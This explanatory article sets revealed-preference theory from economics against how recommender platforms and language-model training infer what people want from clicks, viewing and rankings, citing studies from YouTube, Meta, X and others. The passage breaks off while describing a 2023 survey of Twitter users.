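# How AI assistants could infer people's preferences from behaviour, and how this compares with recommender platforms

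## What are revealed preferences, and how are they read from behaviour?

Revealed preferences are the preferences an observer infers from what people do. Economists contrast them with stated preferences, which people put into words, whether asked or not. The two can differ. In 2017 the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan admitted in *The New York Times* that he drank Diet Coke every day and had never tried a cheaper generic cola, although he claimed to be frugal and knew that switching would save him money for years. McKenzie's *Of Diet Cokes and Brain-Focused Economics* retells the admission and includes Mullainathan's excuse that the saving was too small to matter.

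Mullainathan's stated preference was for thrift, but his purchases revealed a preference for Diet Coke over the cheaper generic. Anyone with his receipts could predict his next purchase, and someone who also knew he had a comfortable income could guess why the price mattered so little to him. But neither the receipts nor his income would show whether he would be happier with the generic, which he had never tasted.

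Software now makes all these kinds of guesses. Recommender platforms, such as video feeds and online shops, choose and rank items for each user by predicting how the user will respond. AI assistants, which are built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text), converse with users and may act for them. Both use a method from economics, and the dispute in economics about that method applies to them too.

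### Samuelson's rule

Economists had long explained purchases by utility, a number for how much a person gets out of a good. By the 1930s they had given up on measuring it and worked instead with the trade-offs between goods that a shopper would just accept. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson argued that this didn't go far enough, because if introspection can't tell us how utility behaves, many people will doubt that it can tell us about the trade-offs either. Prices and purchases, however, are things anyone can observe. Samuelson hoped to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase Alan Isaac quotes in a set of lecture notes. Isaac adds that by 1947 Samuelson allowed that the old and new approaches could complement each other. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the change as a reversal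 of the older theory, in which choice follows from preference. Samuelson's theory starts with choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal way of writing it down.

An observer can infer a preference ordering from a person's purchases only if the purchases are consistent. The simplest consistency requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses A when B is affordable, they should not choose B on another occasion when A is affordable.

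A shopper buys coffee and tea on two days. On the first day, coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas.

| Bundle | Cost when coffee is 2 and tea is 1 | Cost when coffee is 1 and tea is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 coffees, 2 teas | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 2 coffees, 4 teas | 8 | 10 (bought) |

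On the first day, the shopper spent 10 on the coffee-heavy bundle when the tea-heavy bundle would have cost only 8, leaving 2 for more of either drink. That reveals a preference for the coffee-heavy bundle. On the later day, the shopper spent 10 on the tea-heavy bundle when the coffee-heavy bundle would have cost 8. These choices contradict each other because no stable ranking on which more is better will produce both. The shopper also bought more of whichever drink was more expensive, which is odd in itself. The choices would have been consistent if the shopper had bought the tea-heavy bundle on the first day and the coffee-heavy one on the later day, for 8 each time, because the other bundle would have cost 10, more than the shopper spent.

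If the shopper was buying for a guest who drinks tea on the later day, the two purchases no longer contradict each other. The first reveals a preference about drinks for one person and the second a preference about drinks for two, and these need not agree. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ordering, the observer has to describe the options more specifically, as coffee on a relaxed day and tea before a meeting.

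But an observer who can redescribe the options at will can make any pair of choices consistent with the axiom, which then rules out nothing. The receipts alone don't show which differences between the two days matter. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without appealing to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

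They also don't show whether the shopper has stopped liking coffee. Critics have long complained that economists can learn nothing useful from a failed test about how tastes changed. In *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, Blundell (2005) argues that newer methods answer this complaint by providing a powerful test of rationality that also describes how tastes changed. These methods are real progress for the analysis of shopping baskets, but they would not detect the guest.

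### Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies in longer chains of choices. A person might choose A over B, B over C and C over A without ever reversing a choice between two bundles. Economists therefore use a stronger condition, the generalized axiom, which forbids such loops.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is sufficient. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its descendants. The theorem applies to any finite list of a shopper's purchases and the prices at which they were made. Such a list may contain a loop in which the shopper bought each bundle when the next one in the loop cost no more, and in at least one case cost less. If there is no such loop, then some well-behaved utility function exists for which every purchase was the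 best one the shopper could afford, and if there is a loop, no such function exists. "Well-behaved" means that the function has no jumps, always rises when the shopper gets more, and is concave (roughly, extra units add less and less).

The theorem also supplies a test that a computer can run quickly. It looks for a utility level u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for how much an extra unit of money was worth at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

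u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

If A is the coffee-heavy purchase and B is the tea-heavy one, both cost differences are 8 − 10 = −2. The conditions become u(B) ≤ u(A) − 2λ(A) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 2λ(B). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(A) + λ(B)), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so the shopper fails the test.

However, a list of purchases can pass the test without revealing much about the shopper's preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some requirement like "more is better", every list passes, because the shopper could be indifferent between everything. Even with the requirement, a single purchase always passes, and the observer learns very little from it. More generally, according to Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, a finite set of consistent choices may fit more than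 one ordering. The theorem shows that the shopper behaves as if maximising some utility function, but not which function is the shopper's own.

### When choices are noisy

People do reverse themselves, often over nothing much, and a test that a single slip can fail is an awkward tool for data from millions of users. Machine learning mostly relies on a forgiving version. Suppose each option has a fixed utility for the person, that some random disturbance gets added to it on each occasion, and that the person takes whichever total is higher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation: if the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

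P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, and economists call the same formula binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

When the utilities are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. An observer can use the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from the choices. If someone picks coffee over tea 73 times in 100, the odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of 73/27 is 0.99, so coffee's utility exceeds tea's by about 1. The 27 choices of tea no longer contradict a preference for coffee, since they are what one would expect from a person who likes coffee somewhat better. With many options and many choices, a computer searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable, then uses them to predict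 choices not yet observed.

Adding ten to both utilities changes nothing, so only the gap between them matters, and the model measures that gap in units set by the size of the random disturbance. A distracted person with a strong liking for coffee and a careful person with a faint one can therefore both choose it 73% of the time. A group of 100 people in which 73 always drink coffee and 27 always drink tea also produces 73%, although none of them has a gap anywhere near 1.

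Platforms fit models related to Bradley–Terry to clicks, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry and its extension to longer rankings as pervasive in the later training of language models. In that training, paid annotators rank several responses to a prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the higher-ranked ones. The formula assumes that preferences depend only on differences in score and are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also tend to prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that both assumptions fail in practice.

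The data also have problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The fitted score then records which answer won the comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that when annotators want different things, a single score can work like a rule for weighing one group's wishes against another's that nobody wrote down or agreed to.

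### Why choice is imperfect evidence

Both versions of the method assume that the person knew what the options were. Beck uses another of Thoma's examples to show what happens when the person didn't. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. The observer has to know what Sam believed to infer Sam's preference from the choice.

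Another problem is that people can reveal preferences only between options they get to choose between. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the example of a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like it best when both pick *a*, and next best when both pick *b*. Neither player chooses between those two outcomes, because neither controls what the other does. Similarly, if two friends keep meeting at the worse of two cafés because each expects the other to be there, their behaviour doesn't reveal which café they would rather share.

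Habits and rules of thumb can produce a perfectly regular pattern of choices that has little to do with the things chosen. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and takes A without opening either file, because he always takes the one on top. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thought A was the better candidate. Rubinstein and Salant also imagine someone who, through a fault in the "operating system", consistently picks whatever brings the least happiness. This person's choices would pass every test of consistency, but the utility function recovered from them would rank the options in reverse order of the happiness they bring.

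These invented cases show that consistency and satisfaction can diverge, but not how often they do. Weakness of will is surely the most common real case. Some people who are offered candy and an apple will take the candy, though they would have been better off if they had been offered only the apple. Models of regretted online use start from the same idea.

Recording more than the choice itself is part of the remedy. Rubinstein and Salant note that economists usually record only the available options and the one the person took, although the order of a menu or an online product list is often just as easy to observe. Someone who takes the first acceptable item on every list will look fickle unless the observer also records the order, which makes their choices quite predictable.

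### Choice, preference and welfare

Suppose someone skips a concert to sit with a sick relative. They chose the visit, and they probably preferred it too, if "preference" means how they rank the two evenings all things considered. But the concert might well have been better for their own welfare, meaning how well their own life goes.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that revealed preference theory erases these differences by definition. If someone chooses x and rejects y, the theorist declares that the person prefers x, and defines the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers. Sen notes that a single-minded egoist and a "raving altruist" then both turn out to be maximising their own utility, so long as they are consistent. He granted Samuelson that the theory has content, since people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent, but denied that it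 explains much, because it accounts for behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. In Beck's everyday example, "I chose the vegetarian option because I preferred it" would then mean "I chose it because I chose it".

Sen objected that the approach assumes "both too little and too much". It assumes too little because there are other ways to learn what people prefer, such as asking them. It assumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually do. Sen says that a person with no use for those distinctions "must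 be a bit of a fool".

Economists reply by giving up most of those jobs. They say a preference ordering is a compact description of a pattern of choice, and was never meant to describe anyone's mind or happiness. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known defence of this view. A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) accepts the paper's core point that findings in one field cannot contradict findings in another if the two study different things, but objects that the paper comes close to settling by definition what economics is about.

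Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that an observer needs to know Sam's beliefs to make sense of the wasabi case, but only to describe the options properly, as "what Sam takes to be avocado". Preference can then remain a matter of behaviour. Beck disagrees, arguing that economists can have the advantages claimed for this view while treating preferences as mental states, as long as they identify those states by the role they play and leave their inner workings to psychologists. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, argues that the modern theory partly escapes Sen's criticism in the study of consumer choice and markets, but has much more trouble outside them, where people may have no settled ranking at all.

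The reply seems right for people who just want to describe and predict choices. A shop deciding how much cola to order needs only the pattern of purchases. But the reply fails once someone uses the pattern to decide what would be good for the chooser, as economists regularly do. Rubinstein and Salant observe that when economists call one outcome better for everyone, they have in mind what people want, not merely what they would pick. A system that claims to serve its user also has to judge what is good for that user, so the reply does not cover it either.

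One popular response to inconsistent choices is to treat them as mistakes, remove them, and call what remains the person's true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach and its assumption that a consistent chooser is hidden inside the inconsistent one. The Diet Coke example shows how hard it can be to identify the mistakes. Mullainathan called the habit a failure but also said that the money didn't matter. If it really doesn't, it isn't clear that there is a mistake to remove.

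## What do today's recommender platforms infer from clicks, viewing and purchases?

Suppose a woman with a faulty bicycle watches nine minutes of a twelve-minute video on adjusting gears, then closes the app. The platform logs her account, the video, the time and the share she watched, 75%. She gave no rating or reason. Engineers call such a record implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that serves as evidence of preference without the user being asked.

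When she next opens the app, the platform has a moment to choose a page of videos from a library of billions. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes how large platforms such as YouTube do this in stages. One model cuts the library to a few hundred candidates, another scores them and keeps a few dozen, and a final step arranges the page. The line about the gears video can affect every stage.

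### Collaborative filtering

The older way to use such a log is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from everyone's. If many people who watched the gears video also watched one on brakes, the system can recommend the brakes video to her without having to know what either video is about.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, worked out an influential version for a digital television service. They had four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. For each household and programme, they counted how many times the household had watched it and called the number r, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. From r they derived a preference p, which is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it didn't, and a confidence c in that preference:

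c = 1 + α × r

"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" calculates confidence as 1 plus α times the number of viewings, and reports that α = 40 worked well. A programme the household watched twice then gets a confidence of 81, and one it never watched gets 1. The unwatched programme counts only as weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the household may never have heard of it.

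The model represents each household and each programme by an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare them. To predict a preference, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If a household has (0.9, 0.1) and a programme has (0.8, 0.3), the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The computer searches for the lists that make the following total as small as possible, over every pair of household and programme:

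sum of c × (p − prediction)² + a penalty for large numbers

The penalty makes the model less likely to memorise the log. If the household watched the programme twice, the prediction of 0.75 is too low by 0.25 and adds 81 × 0.25², or about 5.1, to the total. If the household never watched it, the prediction is too high by 0.75, an error three times as large, but adds only 0.56. The fitting therefore gives more weight to the programmes people watched. The computer holds the programme lists fixed while it solves for the household lists, then does the reverse, and repeats this about ten times. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the lists stand for, but one may come to reflect a taste for crime drama because the same households kept watching crime dramas.

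Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes that a household had already watched. The model ranked every programme for every household. With 200 numbers per list, the programmes people went on to watch were on average 8.35% of the way down the ranking. A random order would have put them at 50%. Ranking programmes by popularity, in the same order for every household, put them at 16.46%, so much of the improvement over a random order didn't depend on personalisation.

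The researchers also had to adjust the data by hand. Some recorders had captured the same programme hundreds of times, so in the tests they replaced the simple confidence formula with a logarithmic one, under which 200 viewings count only about 29% more than one. They also discounted programmes that came on without a change of channel, because the viewer might have been asleep. The third programme in a row counted for half and the fifth for about 2%. These are sensible guesses about why a television was on, which the set-top box did not record.

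### Long histories

The order of events makes no difference to this model, so a household that moved from cartoons to cookery gets the same list of numbers as one that did the reverse. Current recommenders mostly treat behaviour as a sequence and process it with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer learns how much weight to give each past event when predicting the next one.

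*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which serves billions of users on a video platform. Each event enters the model as the sum of two embeddings, one for the item and one for what the user did with it, such as liking it or watching it to the end. A history can contain about 16,000 events. For each candidate video, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, including liking it, commenting on it and watching it to the end.

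A standard transformer compares every event in a history with every earlier one, so a history twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Meta's engineers restricted most of these comparisons and ran the later layers on recent events only. In 30-day live tests against the previous model, a measure of consumption, the category that includes watch time, rose by 4.1%, and measures of engagement such as likes and shares rose by 2% to 8%. Two of the company's "top-line" measures, a category that includes visits and daily users, rose by 0.217% and 0.037%. Meta considers these large gains too, but the new model evidently did much more to increase viewing and reactions than to bring people back.

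Longer histories help because they contain more information. LinkedIn's engineers tried histories of 32 to 1,024 events, and *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that lengthening them gave the most consistent improvement. The paper explains that a deeper network adds capacity but no new information about the user. *GEMs* (2026) reports that total watch time on a lighter edition of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou rose by 0.35% when a model could use more than a person's last 256 actions.

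The timing of a like also helps. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that gives extra weight to likes that come late in a video, on the reasoning that the viewer has seen more of what they are approving. This change raised watch time by 0.13% and the interaction rate by 3.5%.

Advertisers benefit from the same methods. *LLaTTE* (2026) describes the "largest user model at Meta", which does the heavy computation on a person's history ahead of time so a smaller model can choose an advertisement quickly. This system raised conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and short videos.

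Larger models don't improve predictions equally for all kinds of user activity. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) fits curves to the accuracy of models of increasing size on three groups of activity. For one group, the curve flattens at 0.604, on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks the right item first, and the best model tested had almost reached that level. The engineers expect even larger models to add little for this group unless there is also a change in what the models predict or how the service uses them.

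### Language models inside recommenders

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube now gives its users' watch histories to a model built from Gemini, Google's large language model. A language model can't pick from billions of videos by title, so the system compresses each video's text, images and sound into a short series of codes that run from general to specific. The engineers train the system to give similar codes to videos that the same people often watch, so the codes include the kind of information used in collaborative filtering.

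The model's input records the nine minutes on gears as the video's codes, its channel, the share watched, the minutes watched and the hours since. The input has room for about a hundred recent watches. YouTube trains the model to predict the codes of a video the user went on to click, and favours clicks that score well on a measure its engineers designed. The model then generates several codes as candidates for the next page. More than 95% of the codes it generates belong to real videos.

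To test how much a language model's general knowledge contributes, He and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how often its ten suggestions included the video a person watched next.

| Starting point | No extra training | Extra training on watch histories and video descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

General knowledge helped, but it added only one percentage point once the model had been trained on YouTube's own data. In live experiments, He and colleagues added the new model's suggestions to the pool, and in the control group they let the best existing model add the same number. Compared with the control group, views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for short ones. The new model also showed a wider range of videos. It took 2.6 times as many different long videos, and 13 times as many short ones, to account for 95% of what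 it showed.

Other companies report gains from related systems. On the app Kwai in Brazil, a model that generates codes in this way supplies 57% of the videos people are shown (*Multi-Decoder OneRec*, 2026). Giving the model separate outputs for watch time, sharing and new videos increased usage time by 0.37%. *NEXT* (2026) describes a model that uses images and text to suggest what might sensibly follow a video. When a short-video platform tested it at a scale of about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53%.

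The largest figure comes from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site, where a generative recommender on the homepage produced 25.3% more sales by value than a traditional one in a test from 24 September to 9 October 2026. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) presents this as a comparison of whole systems. The new training method alone added 3.4% over an existing generative recommender, with a margin of error from 0.8% to 6.1%.

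A language model can also take purchase records as ordinary sentences. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) turned the records of 1,500 retail customers into written profiles that covered, for example, price sensitivity, favourite categories and repeat purchases. On a hard set of purchase predictions, their model did little better than chance when the prompt contained no evidence about similar items. It scored about 60% when the prompt named similar items, and 95.9% when a single line spelled out the similarity. With that line, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 73.4%. Most of the success came from how clearly the prompt stated the evidence, so it is hard to credit the model with a deep understanding of the customer.

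### Ranking by predicted actions

Once the platform has its candidates, it must rank them using several predictions about each one. Say two of the candidates for the woman with the bicycle are a tutorial on cleaning chains and a compilation of cycling crashes. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chain tutorial | Crash compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
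| Finishes the video | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Comments | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Presses "not interested" | −40 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Score** | | **0.51** | **0.58** |

The tutorial scores 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.51 and the compilation scores 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.58, so the compilation comes first, although she is less likely to finish it and three times as likely to reject it. If the company lowers the weight on comments from 5 to 2, the scores become 0.48 and 0.40 and the tutorial comes first, even though her predicted behaviour is the same. The economists' choice models derive utilities from the chooser's own decisions, but here the company decides how much a comment is worth.

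X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights it gives to users' actions. Antipov (2026) described the August 2026 release in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. Marking a post "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting its author −58.8 and reporting it −234.

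X multiplies each action's weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. A report's weight is 468 times the size of a like's, but a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely. If a like has a 5% chance and a report a 0.005% chance, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. X's developers added a note to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow then keeps 75% of its score, and each further post by the same author counts for less, down to a quarter.

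The weights X gives these signals also change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's code by a user named Mick, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November, by which time a like had a weight of 0.708. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. A post can therefore rise or fall in someone's feed without any change in that person's tastes.

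Anyone can now look up the weight that X applies to the predicted probability of a reply, but it is much harder to find out why the model predicts that a given person will reply. In the documentation for xAI's *x algorithm*, the developers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now rely on a transformer adapted from the company's Grok language model. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the code less transparent than it looks. Older versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts, while in the newer one a learned model controls the selection.

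### Predicting what a visit is for

Yuyan Wang, a marketing professor at Stanford who used to work at Google DeepMind, argues that platforms should also predict what a user has come for. Someone opening a food-delivery app may want something healthy without searching for it. Stanford University's *Behavioral insights enhance AI-driven recommendations* quotes Wang's example of a Saturday night on YouTube. The particular video a user chooses may be hard to predict, but the wish for something new on a Saturday night may be quite regular.

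Wang and colleagues studied two intents on YouTube, exploration and familiarity. They couldn't observe intent directly, so they inferred it from behaviour. A visit counted as exploration if the person watched a video from a channel they had never watched before. They trained a neural network to predict exploration from past viewing, the current session and the time of day. Given one visit with exploration and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the visit with exploration about 73% of the time. Exploration was more common in longer sessions, perhaps because people first caught up with their regular channels, and among people who tended to abandon videos early. A person's tendency to explore varied a good deal by the hour but stayed fairly steady from day to day.

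The system uses the prediction to arrange the page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a 60% chance that the user is exploring. It fills the top slot with a video from a new channel, which an exploring user would choose half the time and a user looking for something familiar would never choose. It then picks the second video on the assumption that the user rejected the first. There is a 30% chance that the user is exploring and rejects the first video, and a 40% chance that the user wants something familiar and rejects it. After a rejection, the chance that the user is exploring therefore falls to 30/70, or about 43%, which makes a familiar channel more attractive for the second slot.

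In the live experiment, the number of daily users rose by 0.05%, and "user enjoyment", a measure that combines time spent, survey answers and checks on quality, rose by 0.09%. Both increases are small, though Wang and colleagues note that daily use at YouTube is close to saturation. The results for visits near the 80th percentile for predicted exploration are more telling. On those visits, the new system showed about as many unfamiliar channels as the old one, yet people watched 4% more from them, apparently because it chose better moments, or better channels, for something new.

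It is less clear whether the model had found an intent. The woman with the bicycle had probably never watched that mechanic's channel before, so her visit would count as exploration, even though she only wanted to fix her gears. The model predicts "exploration" as a category of action, and treating that category as a person's purpose is the researchers' interpretation.

### What Facebook likes gave away

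Records of behaviour can also reveal facts about a person that no one set out to collect. In a classic study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers to 100 numbers per person and used those to predict information from questionnaires and profiles. Given one man and one woman, the model could tell which was which 93% of the time. It was right 85% of the time for a Democrat and a Republican, and 88% for a gay man and a straight man, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Given one person whose parents had separated before that person turned 21 and one whose parents had not, it was right only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

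These figures are for telling apart two people, one from each group, which is easier than picking out the people with a trait from a whole population. When a trait is rare, a model that does well on pairs can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared personality predictions from Facebook likes with ratings by people who knew the volunteers. The 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56 on average, and ratings by a Facebook friend at 0.49. The model needed about 10 likes to match the accuracy of a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. But the friends answered only ten questions each, and the study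 measured accuracy against the volunteers' self-ratings, which the model had also been trained to predict. The comparison therefore leaves out much of what a spouse knows, because such questionnaires don't ask about it.

The studies show that the kind of compressed numbers a recommender uses to predict clicks can contain information about whether someone is a Democrat or an extravert, even if the recommender never labels anyone this way and nobody extracts the information.

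### Live experiments

A platform's advantage over surveys and purchase records is that it can change what people see and measure how they respond. Kuaishou gave a new search method to 5% of its users, around 20 million people, and compared them with another 5% for a week. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that total time in the main app rose by 0.12%, with a margin of error from 0.04% to 0.20%. For someone who spends two hours a day in the app, that is about nine seconds, which is too small a change for a questionnaire to detect.

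Random assignment also protects against crediting recommendations for viewing that would have happened anyway. People who receive more cycling videos watch more of them, but they might have searched for those videos themselves. According to Stanford University's article, recommendations account for more than 70% of watch time on YouTube and Netflix, but that figure doesn't measure how much people would have watched without them. Comparing randomly chosen groups can at least measure the effect of a change to the system.

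Platforms also receive this evidence immediately. YouTube retrained its intent model every six hours, and its Gemini-based recommender learns from about 250 million examples a day. If thousands of people abandon a video after ten seconds in the morning, the models can use that by that evening. Platforms' experiments still mostly optimise activity on the service, which may or may not be good for the person.

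### What the platform cannot see

Almost none of this data records why people acted. As Hu and colleagues pointed out, a purchase may be a gift, and a buyer may be disappointed with what they bought. It can also be unclear who acted. Hu and colleagues expected to make better predictions for heavy viewers because they had more data on them, but accuracy was about the same for everyone except households with almost no history. They suspected that the heaviest viewers were often whole families sharing one television, so the extra data came from more people.

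A service also can't observe what people do outside it. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each platform builds its own profile of the same person from their behaviour on that platform, keeps it private and shapes it to the platform's goals. The woman with the bicycle may have fixed her gears, taken the bike to a shop or sold it. If she never watches another repair video, the app has much the same evidence in each case, and a shop that sells her a new bicycle may have no record of the nine minutes.

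A user's history also contains no sign of whether she would have liked a video that the platform never showed her and she never searched for. Tests on old logs have the same gap. *NEXT* points out that they reward a model for repeating past engagement and penalise a sensible suggestion that the old system never made. A live experiment fills this gap for the videos it shows, but most of a library of billions will never appear on any one person's page.

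## Does online behaviour show what people want?

A platform's live experiments can show that a new recommender makes people watch more, but not whether they are glad they did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may keep eating them while hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

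Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform without the profit motive that people often blame for this sort of problem. The platform aims only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it can observe only their engagement, meaning measured activity, which in this model is the length of a visit.

### A user with two sides

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, one at a time. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The user also has a deliberate side, which looks ahead. It decides whether to visit the platform at all, and whether to continue whenever the impulsive side has no interest in doing so. Four numbers describe the situation:

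- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate side while that side is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate side is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second phase, the deliberate side has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives

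average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. W is always 1 in the invented cases below.

| Content | p | q | v | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 1.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 5/6 | 1.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
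| More moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1.4 | 6 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1.4 | 7 | 0 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 9/10 | 1.1 | 10 | 1 |

The second and third rows look the same to the platform because visits grow from five items to six in both. But the user is better off in one and has lost half the original utility in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until p passes 2/3, when the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero utility.

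The last row describes a case without impulse, something like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The user watches twice as much as at the starting point and gets half as much out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can differ from the most useful content in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

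Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too. In the model, if the content's value on reflection (v) rises quickly enough with its moreishness (p), utility and engagement rise together for a while before they diverge.

In the model, people get less out of longer visits when impulse tends to outlast interest (p is greater than q) and an item is worth less than twice the alternative. A platform could run surveys to find out whether it is in this situation. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a few thousand answers might be enough to show whether satisfaction rises or falls with time spent. The platform can also look at how many people visit, because the deliberate side decides whether to visit. Meta's new video recommender increased viewing much more than it increased return visits. Moreishness would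 produce that pattern, but so would a real improvement to a service that most of its users already opened every day.

The model shows how a well-meaning platform could fail without noticing, but it can't show how often this happens, which depends on what people think of the things they are shown.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them before the survey. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about each tweet, including whether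 they wanted to see tweets like it.

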